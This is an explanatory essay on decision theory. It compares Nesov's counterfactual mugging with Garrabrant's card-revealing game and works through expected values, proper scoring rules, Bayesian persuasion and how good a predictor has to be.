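# Counterfactual mugging and the card-revealing game

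## What is counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A stranger tells you that you have lost a coin toss and asks you for $100. You will get nothing in return. If you had won, the stranger would have given you $10,000, provided you are someone who pays after losing. The stranger is honest and an excellent judge of what people would do. The puzzle is whether to pay.

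The problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It is called a mugging because someone walks up and asks for your money, and counterfactual because the only reason to pay is what would have happened if you had won a coin toss that you lost. Being someone who pays looks like an excellent bet before the toss but like throwing away $100 afterwards. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the problem as equivalent to a small card game in which a player does better on average by committing to keep a harmless card hidden.

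### The offer

Nesov calls the stranger Omega, a stock character who also appears, playing a different game, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which Nesov lists as related reading. There, Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has correctly predicted people's choices on all 100 occasions so far.

Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Tails is the paying branch, which is the one you are in, and heads is the reward branch, where your willingness to pay would have earned you the $10,000.

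Nesov then shuts the exits. Omega plays no tricks with words: it did toss the coin and it would have paid. It can work out what you would do if asked, even in the branch where it never asks. Whatever you answer, nothing else in the world goes differently as a result, so you have no reputation to build. You will never meet Omega again, which rules out paying today in the hope of a luckier toss tomorrow. And you first hear of the game when the coin has already landed. (A postscript makes the coin deterministic as well, so that practically no version of you anywhere sees heads.)

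One reader of Nesov's post offered an everyday version that helps show what these stipulations do. A company is selling the last two tickets of a $10,000 draw at $100 each. You are out, so a neighbour buys one for you with his own money, picks the loser, and afterwards asks you for his $100. The ticket was a good buy, since a 50% chance of $10,000 for $100 gains you $4,900 on average, and a couple of readers thought you should repay him. Others objected that the cases differ. You will go on living near this man, and repaying him may encourage him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the winnings from you if he had expected you not to repay him. With Omega, you have no friendship to maintain, and the reward depends strictly on your willingness to pay.

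### Before the toss and after it

Expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Nesov works it out from the standpoint of someone who has not yet seen the coin land. If you would pay, it comes to

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

If you would refuse, no money changes hands in either branch, and the expected value is $0.

| | Tails (paying branch) | Heads (reward branch) | Expected value before the toss |
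|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| You would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Now the coin lands tails and Omega tells you so. Updating means replacing your earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what you have observed. Here heads drops from 0.5 to 0 and tails rises from 0.5 to 1. With the new weights, the same sum for paying is

1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100,

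while refusing is still worth $0. Your tastes have not changed, and you have found no mistake in the first calculation. Only the weights are different. The usual labels for the two standpoints are *ex ante*, before you know how the coin fell, and *ex post*, after you know. Both sums are correct, and the dispute is over which of them should guide someone who is standing in front of Omega with $100 in her pocket.

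Paying can have the higher ex ante expected value even if Omega is fallible. Suppose that on heads Omega predicts payment with probability *p* if you are a payer and *q* if you are a refuser. The payer then expects −$50 + $5,000*p* and the refuser expects $5,000*q*, so it is better to be a payer whenever *p* − *q* is more than 0.01. A predictor who is right about each kind of person 51% of the time is accurate enough, since 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. People who object to assuming perfect prediction therefore face the same problem with a mediocre predictor. The exact amounts also matter little, because with a fair coin and a perfect predictor, any reward larger than the cost gives the payer a positive expected value.

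The two sums also evaluate different things, an act and a policy. An act is a single thing you do, such as handing over this $100 now. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions, which means a rule that fixes what you will do for each thing you might see. In Nesov's game, only Omega's request calls for a decision, so there are two policies, to pay if asked and to refuse if asked. Omega's reward depends on your policy, because on heads you do nothing, but you receive $10,000 if you would have paid on tails and nothing if you would have refused.

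An *updateful* chooser picks the best act given what she has observed, so she keeps her money. An *updateless* chooser pays, because she follows the policy that was best before the observation.

### Binding yourself in advance

If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have precommitted, and there would be little to argue about. Precommitting means binding yourself to an act before you learn whether it will lose you money. In Nesov's example, you sign a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and you don't pay. After tails, you then choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so even an updateful chooser pays. Omega foresees this and gives you the $10,000 on heads. For someone who knows she would otherwise refuse, signing raises the expected value of the game from $0 to $4,950. If she cares only about money, she should be willing to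 pay any amount below that for the contract.

Nesov deliberately rules out this option by having you learn of the game too late to sign anything. You face no penalty for refusing, so whether you pay depends only on how you think, or what he calls "your ritual of cognition". He ends his post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning, which was the accepted test of good reasoning on LessWrong.

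Three theories of choice come up constantly in the answers:

- Causal decision theory (CDT), as Joyce (2009) states it in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, holds that an agent should do what causes good outcomes, whatever bad outcomes her act may merely indicate.
- Evidential decision theory (EDT) favours the act that would be the best news to hear you had taken, in the gloss that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give in *Functional Decision Theory*.
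- Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), has the agent follow the policy that was best before she observed anything.

Dai published his proposal less than five months after Nesov's post and used counterfactual mugging as its first worked example, with heads and tails swapped. An agent who follows UDT pays. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent who follows CDT or EDT refuses when Omega asks, but would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. The entry calls this dynamic inconsistency, which means that the agent's choice in a situation differs from the plan she would make for it, even though her preferences stay the same.

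### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

Counterfactual mugging belongs to a family of problems about predictors, and its conclusion is harder to accept than those of the better-known ones. The oldest is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or just the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected you to leave the transparent box behind. People who take only the opaque box average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000, which is the sure thousand plus a 1% chance of the million. Causal decision theorists deny that it is rational to take only the opaque box, even though people who do so end up richer on average.

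The argument from commitment also comes up here. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes followed EDT. They argued instead that committing to one box makes it likely that the million is there. After some discussion, many of them agreed that the same reasoning supports taking one box even when both boxes are transparent, where EDT favours taking both. These students were already willing to let a commitment outweigh what they could see, and counterfactual mugging requires the same willingness for less in return.

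Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, looks even closer to counterfactual mugging. Your car has broken down in the desert, and the only other driver around will take you home for a large reward, which you can pay only once you are there. You cannot lie convincingly, so if you would not pay once home, the driver can tell and leaves you where you are. Once you are home, paying is a pure loss, just as it is with Omega after tails. But unlike someone paying Omega after tails, you have already benefited from being a person who would pay, because that is why the driver took you home.

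Omega gives the payer nothing comparable. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks both payers and refusers for $100 and gives neither the $10,000, so refusers end up $100 better off. Paying has a benefit only if you count the heads branch, which did not happen.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski distinguishes *all-upside* from *mixed-upside* cases. In all-upside cases, updateless reasoning is better for the agent in the situation she is actually in. In mixed-upside cases, of which counterfactual mugging is his example, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist by the time she chooses. How large that gain looks depends entirely on her prior, the probabilities she started from. By this distinction, Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker are all-upside.

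One reader of Demski's post thought that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case, and that the difference is whether you would still be in your present situation if you chose differently. In counterfactual mugging you would be, and this seems the more exact way to say what is peculiar about Nesov's problem. The hitchhiker is an example of the other kind of case. If the driver reads faces perfectly, nobody who would refuse to pay ever gets home, so a hitchhiker tempted to keep her money can reflect that she would not be there if she were going to keep it. You can't reason this way after tails, because the coin can land tails even if you refuse Omega.

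### Where the problem came from

Nesov's post appeared on 19 March 2009, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, the month after Yudkowsky started LessWrong. The idea is older than the name. On 30 May 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran published a blog post, *Different Ideas About Newcomb Cases*, about his conversations with Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Von Korff had come up with a decision rule in which you plan all your future choices now, to maximise your expected utility as things stand, and then stick to the plan.

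Von Korff imagined a traveller in Ancient Greece to show how strange the consequences could be. Each day she meets either a beggar or a god on the road. If she meets a beggar, she can choose whether to give him a penny. If she meets a god, the god gives her a gold coin if and only if she would have given a penny had she met a beggar instead. Under von Korff's rule, even a selfish traveller gives the beggar a penny, although she seems to have no reason to once she is facing him. If beggars and gods are equally common, giving a penny on half of her days brings her a gold coin on the other half.

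Easwaran found this behavior very odd, but he granted that it seems the best overall plan from the point of view of someone who does not yet know whom she will meet. Von Korff replied that if people had no other way to get food, they would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread quickly.

Carl Shulman quoted all this in 2013 in a comment under Nesov's post. He wrote that von Korff "reinvents" counterfactual mugging, although von Korff had described the problem about two years before Nesov. The structure is the same, since meeting the beggar corresponds to tails and meeting the god to heads, but von Korff's reply depends on repeated encounters, which Nesov removed. The Greek traveller is on the road every day, so if she gives pennies she also collects gold coins in her own lifetime, and her neighbours can watch her do it. In Nesov's version Omega comes only once, and someone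 who pays after seeing tails never collects anything.

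## How does the card-revealing game work, and why does silence cost less on average?

The card-revealing game has two ordinary players, one card and a small bet on a probability, with no Omega. Scott Garrabrant published the first version in 2018, with players called A and B. He and Abram Demski renamed them Alice and Bob in *Embedded Agency*.

### The rules

A round has four steps.

1. Alice draws a card at random. It is high or low, each with probability 1/2, and only she sees it.
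2. She may show the card to Bob or keep it hidden.
3. Bob states a probability *p* that the card is high.
4. Alice loses *p*² dollars, whichever card she has. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high.

Alice loses 25¢ if Bob states 0.5, 81¢ if he states 0.9, and a full dollar if he states 1. Her loss depends only on Bob's number, so she wants it to be as low as possible. A high card costs her money only to the extent that Bob suspects she has it.

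A few further conditions serve the same purpose as Nesov's stipulations about Omega. Alice plays only once, so she has no reputation to protect. Bob sits in another room, so he cannot read her face. But he is very good at reasoning about her and can work out what she would do with each card. In all the calculations below, he knows her policy exactly, for instance because he saw her commit to it.

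Suppose Alice sees that her card is low. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. This is the best result the game allows, so showing the card seems at first to be the obvious choice.

### Why Bob gives an honest answer

Alice's calculations of her losses depend on Bob stating the probability he really believes. He does so because his penalty is a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty on stated probabilities that a guesser minimises in expectation by stating the one he really believes.

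The proof takes two lines. Let *r* be Bob's true probability that the card is high, and let *p* be the number he states. He thinks he will lose (1 − *p*)² with probability *r* and *p*² with probability 1 − *r*, so his expected loss is

L(*p*) = *r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*².

Differentiating with respect to *p* gives

L′(*p*) = −2*r*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *r*)*p* = 2(*p* − *r*).

The derivative is negative when *p* is below *r* and positive when *p* is above it. Bob's expected loss therefore falls until *p* reaches *r* and then rises, so he minimizes it by stating exactly *r*.

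The expected loss equals (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). Bob cannot avoid the second term, which comes from not knowing the card. The first term is the extra loss he expects from misstating his belief. If he believes 0.6, stating 0.7 adds 1¢ to his expected loss, and rounding up to 1 adds 16¢.

Squaring Bob's losses gives him a reason to state his actual probability. Suppose instead that he lost 1 − *p* dollars on a high card and *p* dollars on a low one. His expected loss would be *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*, where *r* is the probability he assigns to a high card. This is linear in *p*, so if he thought a high card 60% likely, he would do best by stating 1, and Alice would lose a dollar.

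Bob's penalty, now called the Brier score, is older than the game. It is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event, here "the card is high", happens and 0 if it does not. Brier, who worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast is. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open still uses his score to rate its forecasters.

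Waghmare and Ziegel define the idea for forecasts of any kind. Let S(P, Q) be the penalty a forecaster expects if she states the distribution P while believing Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and *strictly* proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Bob's rule is strictly proper because the fine (*p* − *r*)² is zero only when *p* = *r*.

They also point out that you can multiply a score by a positive constant, or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing what the forecaster should state. So the stakes could be thousands of dollars. Bob could also receive a flat fee for taking part, which would explain why he plays a game in which he can otherwise only lose money. Even using a different strictly proper rule for Bob wouldn't change Alice's losses, because she only needs him to say what he thinks.

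A scoring rule cannot keep Bob honest if Alice can bribe him, so Garrabrant's first version assumes that Bob is not trying to make a deal. A calculation that is not in his text shows why this assumption matters. Suppose Alice hides her card and Bob's honest probability is 1/2. If he says 1/4 instead, her loss falls from 25¢ to 6.25¢, while his expected loss rises only from 25¢ to 31.25¢. Alice could pay him 10¢ in advance to say 1/4, and both would expect to come out ahead.

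### What showing and hiding cost

If Alice never shows her card, her silence gives Bob no information, so his probability stays at 1/2. She then loses (1/2)² = 1/4 of a dollar whether her card is low or high.

Now suppose that her policy is to show the card if it is low and hide it if it is high. With a low card she loses nothing. With a high card she stays silent, but Bob knows that she would have shown him a low one. He states 1 and she loses a dollar. Her expected loss is

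0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = 50¢.

*Embedded Agency* adds that if Alice always shows the low card, she might as well show the high card too, because hiding it reveals it just as reliably. She can show or hide each of the two cards, so she has four policies if she does not randomise, and three of them always reveal which card she holds.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card (paying branch) | Loss with a high card (reward branch) | Expected loss |
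|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only a low card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a high card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

In the last three rows, Bob always learns the card, either by seeing it or by inferring it. He has to guess only if Alice never shows it. Never showing costs her 25¢ more than the other policies when the card is low and 75¢ less when it is high. Each card comes up half the time, so she is 25¢ better off on average.

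Never showing the card is also the safer policy. It costs Alice exactly 25¢ whatever she draws, while under the alternatives she loses either nothing or a dollar. If she dislikes risk, she has another reason, before she draws, to prefer silence.

Alice can easily miss the advantage of staying silent when she holds the low card, because silence helps her only in the case where she draws the high one. To see the advantage, she has to ask what Bob would have believed if her card had been high. Demski and Garrabrant call this an *observation counterfactual*, a supposition about what the world would be like if you had observed something else. If Alice never asks this question, she shows every low card, so Bob can tell that any card she hides is high.

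People who handle confidential business run into the same problem. If a company denies every false rumour of a takeover and answers "no comment" when the rumour is true, journalists will soon learn to read "no comment" as a yes. To keep its real takeovers quiet, the company must also say "no comment" when a rumour is false, even if a denial would help it. Someone who refuses to answer may therefore have no secret, and may be refusing so that her refusals will be uninformative when she does have one.

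### Showing the low card some of the time

Perhaps Alice could compromise by showing just enough low cards to save some money without making Bob too suspicious. *Embedded Agency* compares only the two extremes, at 25¢ and 50¢. The figures for the policies in between are a further calculation from the same rules.

Let Alice show a low card with probability *q* and never show a high one. Bob knows *q*, but if he sees no card he cannot tell whether she has a high card or a low one that she happened to hide. A high card always leads to silence, which contributes 1/2 to the probability of silence. A low card leads to silence with probability 1 − *q*, which contributes (1 − *q*)/2. The total is (2 − *q*)/2, and Bob's probability of a high card after silence is the share of that total that comes from high cards:

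*p* = (1/2) ÷ ((2 − *q*)/2) = 1/(2 − *q*).

Alice loses money only when she is silent. Her expected loss is the probability of silence times *p*²:

(2 − *q*)/2 × 1/(2 − *q*)² = 1/(2(2 − *q*)).

The denominator shrinks as *q* grows, so every increase in *q* makes her worse off on average.

| *q* | Bob's probability after silence | Average loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
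|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 25¢ | 25¢ | 1/4 (25¢) |
| 1/10 | 10/19 | 24.9¢ | 27.7¢ | 5/19 (26.3¢) |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 22.2¢ | 44.4¢ | 1/3 (33.3¢) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $1 | 1/2 (50¢) |

The row for *q* = 1/10 shows that revealing a few low cards is a bad compromise. One low card in ten now costs Alice nothing instead of 25¢, but Bob is a little more suspicious of silence, so each of the other nine costs her 27.7¢. Averaged over all her low cards, she saves less than a tenth of a cent, while each high card costs her 2.7¢ more than before. She saves much on low cards only if she shows most of them, and by then silence is very expensive.

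Her expected loss also grows faster as *q* increases. It rises by 8.3¢ as *q* goes from 0 to 1/2, and by another 16.7¢ as *q* goes from 1/2 to 1.

### Why Bob's uncertainty saves Alice money

A single formula covers all of these cases and works for any deck. It isn't given in either version of the game, but it follows from their rules in a few steps. Let *h* be the probability that Alice draws a high card, which has been 1/2 so far.

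Whatever policy Alice follows, Bob's stated probability averages out to *h*. For each thing Bob might see, such as a low card or no card, we can multiply the probability that he sees it by the probability of a high card that he then states. The product is the probability that he sees it *and* the card is high. Adding these products gives the total probability that the card is high, which is *h*. With *q* = 1/2, for example, Bob sees a low card a quarter of the time and states 0. He sees nothing the other three quarters of the time and states 2/3. The average is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

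So no policy can bring down Bob's average probability. If Alice gets him to state 0 on some occasions by showing low cards, he states more than *h* on others. The only thing she can control is how widely his probability varies around *h*. The usual measure of this is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. For any quantity at all, the average of its square is the square of its average plus its variance. Alice's loss is the square of Bob's probability, so

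Alice's expected loss = *h*² + Var(*p*).

If she never shows her card, Bob always states *h*, so the variance is zero and she loses *h*², her lowest possible average loss. If Bob always learns the card, he states 1 with probability *h* and 0 otherwise, so her expected loss is *h*. Every other policy has an expected loss between these two. With *q* = 1/2 in the original game, the variance is 1/12, so her expected loss is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, as in the table.

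Never showing the card therefore saves Alice an average of *h* − *h*² = *h*(1 − *h*) compared with letting Bob learn it. She saves money with any deck that contains both kinds of card, and she saves the most, 25¢, when half the cards are high. If one card in ten is high, silence costs her 1¢ on average and full disclosure costs 10¢. If nine in ten are high, the averages are 81¢ and 90¢.

Alice's and Bob's expected losses always add up to *h*. When Bob honestly states *p*, he expects to lose *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p* − *p*². Averaged over everything he might see, this is *h* minus the average of *p*², and the average of *p*² is Alice's expected loss. In the original game, they lose 25¢ each if Alice never shows her card. If Bob always learns the card, she loses 50¢ on average and he loses nothing. Before she draws, Bob would therefore pay up to 25¢ for a look at the card, and Alice would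 pay up to 25¢ to prevent it.

Silence costs Alice less on average because her penalty is the square of Bob's probability. With an even deck, she loses an extra 75¢ if that probability rises from 1/2 to 1, but saves only 25¢ if it falls from 1/2 to 0. Disclosure causes each change half the time, which adds 25¢ to her average loss. If she lost *p* dollars instead, the rise and the fall would cancel out, and every policy would cost her *h*. If she lost the square root of *p*, never showing would cost her about 71¢ with an even deck and full disclosure still only 50¢, so she would do better to let Bob see everything. Silence is the better policy when a player would lose more if her opponent became certain she held the bad card than she would save if he became certain she did not.

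### The same result in the theory of persuasion

Economists call a general version of Alice's problem *Bayesian persuasion*. A sender decides in advance what a receiver will be able to learn about the world. The receiver updates his beliefs based on what he sees and acts on them, and his action affects the sender. Economists ask which arrangement is best for the sender.

*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) restates the main result, which comes from a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. The sender can produce any distribution of beliefs in the receiver that averages to his prior, the same constraint that kept Bob's average at *h*. Her best expected payoff is therefore the value of the *concave closure* of her payoff at the prior. If you draw her payoff as a curve above the receiver's possible beliefs, the concave closure is the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the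 curve. At priors where the string is above the curve, the sender gains by releasing some information, and at priors where the two touch, she can do no better than say nothing.

Alice's payoff is −*p*², which falls from 0 when *p* is 0 to −1 when *p* is 1, and its curve bends downwards throughout. Revealing information gives her an average of the payoffs at different points on the curve. Because of the downward bend, that average is never higher than her payoff from staying silent, so silence is best at every prior.

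The same curve gives Alice's average payoff under her other policies. If Bob always learns the card, his belief is either 0 or 1, and her average payoff lies on the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. At the prior of 1/2, that line is at −1/2, which is the expected loss of 50¢, while the curve itself is at −1/4. For *q* = 1/2, Bob's belief is either 0 or 2/3, and the line between those two points of the curve is at −1/3 at the prior. A straight line between two points of this curve always runs below it, so any information that Alice gives Bob lowers her average payoff.

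Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give an example with a similar structure. A politician wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy and can first run a public experiment to find out how well the policy works. The bureaucrat's effort is a concave function of how well he expects the policy to work, so bad news reduces it by more than equally good news increases it. If the two start with the same beliefs, no experiment can raise his effort on average.

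This conclusion is stronger than the comparison of four policies because it covers any signal Alice might send, not only showing cards. She could drop hints or have a friend tell Bob the truth two times out of three, but her expected loss would not fall below 25¢ as long as Bob understood what she was doing.

The condition that both players start with the same beliefs matters. Suppose the deck is even and Alice knows it, but Bob is convinced that 90% of the cards are high. Silence now leaves him at 0.9 and costs her 81¢ whichever card she holds. If she shows him every card, she loses 50¢ on average, as before. She should show this Bob her cards, because the evidence will on average correct a mistake that is costing her money. By the same calculation, never showing beats always showing only if Bob's starting probability is below the square root of 1/2, or about 0.71. This problem does not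 arise in the original game, where both players know that the two cards are equally likely.

In persuasion theory, the sender also moves first. She commits to what the receiver will learn before anyone knows the true state. Alice's 25¢ loss depends on the same order of events, which is why, in *Embedded Agency*, she wants to make a visible commitment before the game begins. Once she has seen a low card, she could avoid the whole loss by revealing it.

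## Is the card game the same problem as counterfactual mugging?

When Alice sees a low card, she is in much the same position as someone who has just heard from Omega that the coin came up tails. She can accept a small loss that does her no good now, or avoid it and be the kind of player who does worse on average. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* goes further and calls the two problems equivalent, but only in a single sentence with no derivation.

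Whether the card game and counterfactual mugging are equivalent depends partly on what "equivalent" means, because game theorists have more than one definition of when two games are the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games*, a game tree shows what happens step by step as the players move, while a matrix gives a higher-level view that centres on outcomes. Two games can have the same outcomes but quite different trees, which is roughly the case here.

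### Matching the branches

The low card corresponds to tails and the high card to heads. Hiding a low card corresponds to paying Omega, and showing it corresponds to refusing.

Alice can only lose money, whereas someone who pays Omega might win $10,000, but this difference depends only on the choice of baseline. Compared with always showing low cards, never showing leaves Alice 25¢ worse off with a low card and 75¢ better off with a high one.

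| | Paying branch | Reward branch | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying Omega instead of refusing | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Hiding a low card instead of showing it | −25¢ | +75¢ | +25¢ |

Measuring both policies from the same baseline cannot change which has the higher expected value. So if Alice cares only about her average loss, her problem is equivalent to one in which Omega asks her for 25¢ on tails and would have given her 75¢ on heads. The reward is three times the cost here, compared with a hundred times in Nesov's version.

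The two problems are still alike after Alice sees that her card is low. She gives the high card a probability of 0, and showing the low card leaves her 25¢ better off, just as refusing to pay Omega leaves you $100 better off. She also can't reason like Parfit's hitchhiker, who would still be in the desert if he were going to refuse to pay, because she would have drawn the same card whatever she was going to do with it.

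In both problems, the reward also depends on the other branch for a similar reason. On heads, Omega works out what you would have done on tails, and when Alice hides a high card, Bob works out what she would have done with a low one.

Poker is a looser match, although people often use it to explain why you should sometimes hide what you hold. One participant in *link counterfactual strategies*, a LessWrong discussion, gives the textbook argument that if you play aggressively on strong hands and never bluff on weak ones, everyone folds when you play aggressively and you never win any money. The reply was that poker would not do, because the aim was to find a game in which the benefits of denying information were counterfactual. A bluff can win the pot in the same hand, since the others may fold. Alice's game fits better because she never gains anything from hiding a low card in that same round.

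### A mugging without a mugger

Garrabrant preferred his version because it removes the predictor's agency. In Nesov's problem, you might suspect Omega of trying to trick you and reject the whole set-up, but in the card game nobody is trying to trick you. Garrabrant thought the player in a sense creates the counterfactual mugging herself by trying to be able to keep secrets.

He had reason to worry about suspicion. In a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, someone posing as Omega announced that the coin had come up tails and asked every reader for $100. One reply was "I don't believe you." Nesov can only stipulate that Omega is honest, and readers must take this on trust. In the card game, Bob has a reason to be honest, because he loses more on average if he misstates his belief. Alice only has to assume that he understands his penalty and wants to keep it small.

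The card game also makes prediction look less mysterious, because Bob thinks about how his opponent would play each hand, as any decent card player does. In counterfactual mugging, you might wonder how Omega can know what you would have done in a situation that never happened, or whether you are a simulation it is running to find out.

### Where the two games differ

The game trees differ from the first move after the draw. On heads, you do nothing and Omega decides whether to pay you, while Alice has a choice with either card, so she has four policies and you have two. But showing a high card guarantees that she loses $1, the most she can lose, so she never does better by showing it. Removing the policies in which she shows a high card leaves two, which correspond to paying and refusing.

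A more important difference is that Omega and Bob are ignorant of different things. Omega knows how the coin fell and has to predict only what you would do. Bob may know exactly how Alice plays and still not know her card, and she loses less money because he doesn't know it. If Bob knew everything, Alice would lose 50¢ on average whatever her policy, whereas a perfect Omega can know everything about the situation without harming you.

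Omega also rewards payers because it happens to have adopted that rule, and you can as easily imagine a predictor who rewards refusers. Bob reports his honest belief rather than rewarding anyone, and Alice's saving follows from the laws of probability. To favour players who show their low cards, he would have to state numbers he didn't believe, and he would lose money by doing so.

Another difference is that Omega asks for $100 whatever it has predicted about you, while the amount Alice loses by hiding a low card depends on what Bob expects of her. Her loss rises from 25¢ if he correctly expects her never to show a low card to a dollar if he is wrongly sure that she would. In the last case, her silence doesn't help her with a high card either, because she loses a dollar then as well. If Omega wrongly predicted that you would refuse, you would also pay for nothing, but you would still pay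 only $100.

Finally, the two problems differ for people who want to avoid risk. Before the toss, being a payer is a gamble, since you give up a certain $0 for an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000. Someone who needs her last $100 for medicine could sensibly turn it down. In the card game, silence is more like insurance, since never showing is also Alice's safer policy. Counting from a baseline, as in the table above, hides this difference because it considers only averages. Hiding a low card is still odd insurance, because Alice pays the premium after learning that she didn't need it.

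Demski and Garrabrant's claim therefore holds for policies and their average payoffs, provided Bob knows how Alice plays. It doesn't hold for the order of moves, the players' attitudes to risk, or what happens when the predictor is imperfect.

### How good does the predictor have to be?

Omega only has to predict slightly better than chance for being a payer to be better ex ante. With Nesov's stakes, the probability that Omega predicts payment must be more than 0.01 higher for a payer than for a refuser. If Omega is right about either with probability *c*, the difference is *c* − (1 − *c*), so *c* must exceed 0.505.

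An Omega who guessed by tossing a second coin would score 0.5, so it has to be only slightly better than that.

Neither version of the card game gives a corresponding figure for Bob, but we can derive one from the rules once we specify how his knowledge of Alice might be imperfect. Suppose Alice comes from a population in which everyone shows low cards. Bob gives weight *a* to her true policy and weight 1 − *a* to the population's habits. If *a* is 1, he knows her policy perfectly, and if *a* is 0, he knows only which population she comes from.

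Say that Alice never shows her card. Bob's estimate of the probability that she would show a low one is then

*q* = *a* × 0 + (1 − *a*) × 1 = 1 − *a*.

When she stays silent, he states 1/(2 − *q*) as before, which is now 1/(1 + *a*), and she loses 1/(1 + *a*)² with either card. If she shows low cards like everyone else, Bob is right about her however little he knows, and her expected loss is 1/2. Silence is therefore better ex ante when

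1/(1 + *a*)² < 1/2, which means *a* > √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

| Weight on Alice's true policy | Bob's probability after silence | Loss if she never shows | Expected loss if she shows low cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 | 50¢ |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 69¢ | 50¢ |
| 0.41 | 0.71 | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 35¢ | 50¢ |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25¢ | 50¢ |

We can compare the two predictors by supposing that Omega reads you correctly with probability *a* and otherwise tosses a coin to decide what to predict. Omega is then right with probability (1 + *a*)/2, so an accuracy of 0.505 corresponds to an *a* of 0.01, while Bob needs an *a* of at least 0.41.

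Most of this gap comes from the ratio of reward to cost. An Omega who asked for 25¢ and offered 75¢, only three times as much, would need an *a* above 1/3. The rest of the gap, from 0.33 to 0.41, arises because the amounts Alice loses or saves by hiding her card change with *a*. When *a* is 0.41, hiding a low card costs her 50¢, twice what it costs when Bob knows her perfectly, and hiding a high one saves her only 50¢.

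The population also matters. Suppose that Alice comes from a town where nobody ever shows a card. Bob is then inclined to read little into her silence, and she can exploit this by showing her low cards and hiding her high ones. He thinks she would show a low card with probability *a*, so he responds to silence by stating 1/(2 − *a*). She loses money only with a high card, and her expected loss is 1/(2(2 − *a*)²). If Bob knows nothing about her personally, this is 12.5¢, half of what she would lose by never showing. Never showing is the better policy only if *a* is above 2 − √2, or about 0.59. So Bob has to be a better judge of character among discreet people than among open ones before never showing saves Alice money. For an Omega with Nesov's stakes, the threshold is 0.01 in either town, even if Omega guesses from local habits when it would otherwise have tossed a coin.

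One reader of the card game remarked that Alice has no real reason to hide a low card unless she thinks Bob is a pretty powerful predictor. The figures largely support this, though Bob need not be superhuman. An old friend might know Alice well enough to predict her choice, but a stranger in the next room probably would not.

### Does reputation do the work?

Garrabrant's practical lesson from his game was to think of it before saying that only people with important secrets "Glomarize". *Consistent glomarization*, a LessWrong text, defines this as answering a question with "I can neither confirm nor deny" or something similarly ambiguous, and explains why you have to do it consistently. In its example, a lawyer asks a witness about sleeping with a certain man in New York, then in Chicago, then in Miami. The witness refuses to answer the first two questions and says no to the third. Even if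 the denial is true, it makes the two refusals look like confessions.

The witness also has an ordinary reason to refuse the third question, because the lawyer really has asked about New York and Chicago, whereas Alice has only one card. Another reader of Garrabrant's post agreed that the game was a clean example of Glomarization, but doubted that Alice stays silent because of the high card she might have drawn. This reader would show the low card if the game were unique and no information leaked out of it, for instance if someone erased Bob's memory of it afterwards. In real life, the reader argued, showing the card changes Bob's picture of you, which affects how he will reason about you in similar games and may even affect how people close to him reason about people like you.

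Erasing Bob's memory removes only one of the two ways reputation could matter, which is Alice's fear of what he will think in later games. It doesn't change what he already knew about her when he stated his probability. The comparison between 25¢ and 50¢ is for a single round and depends entirely on that knowledge. So before she draws, Alice still prefers to be a player who never shows her card, even if she and Bob will never meet again.

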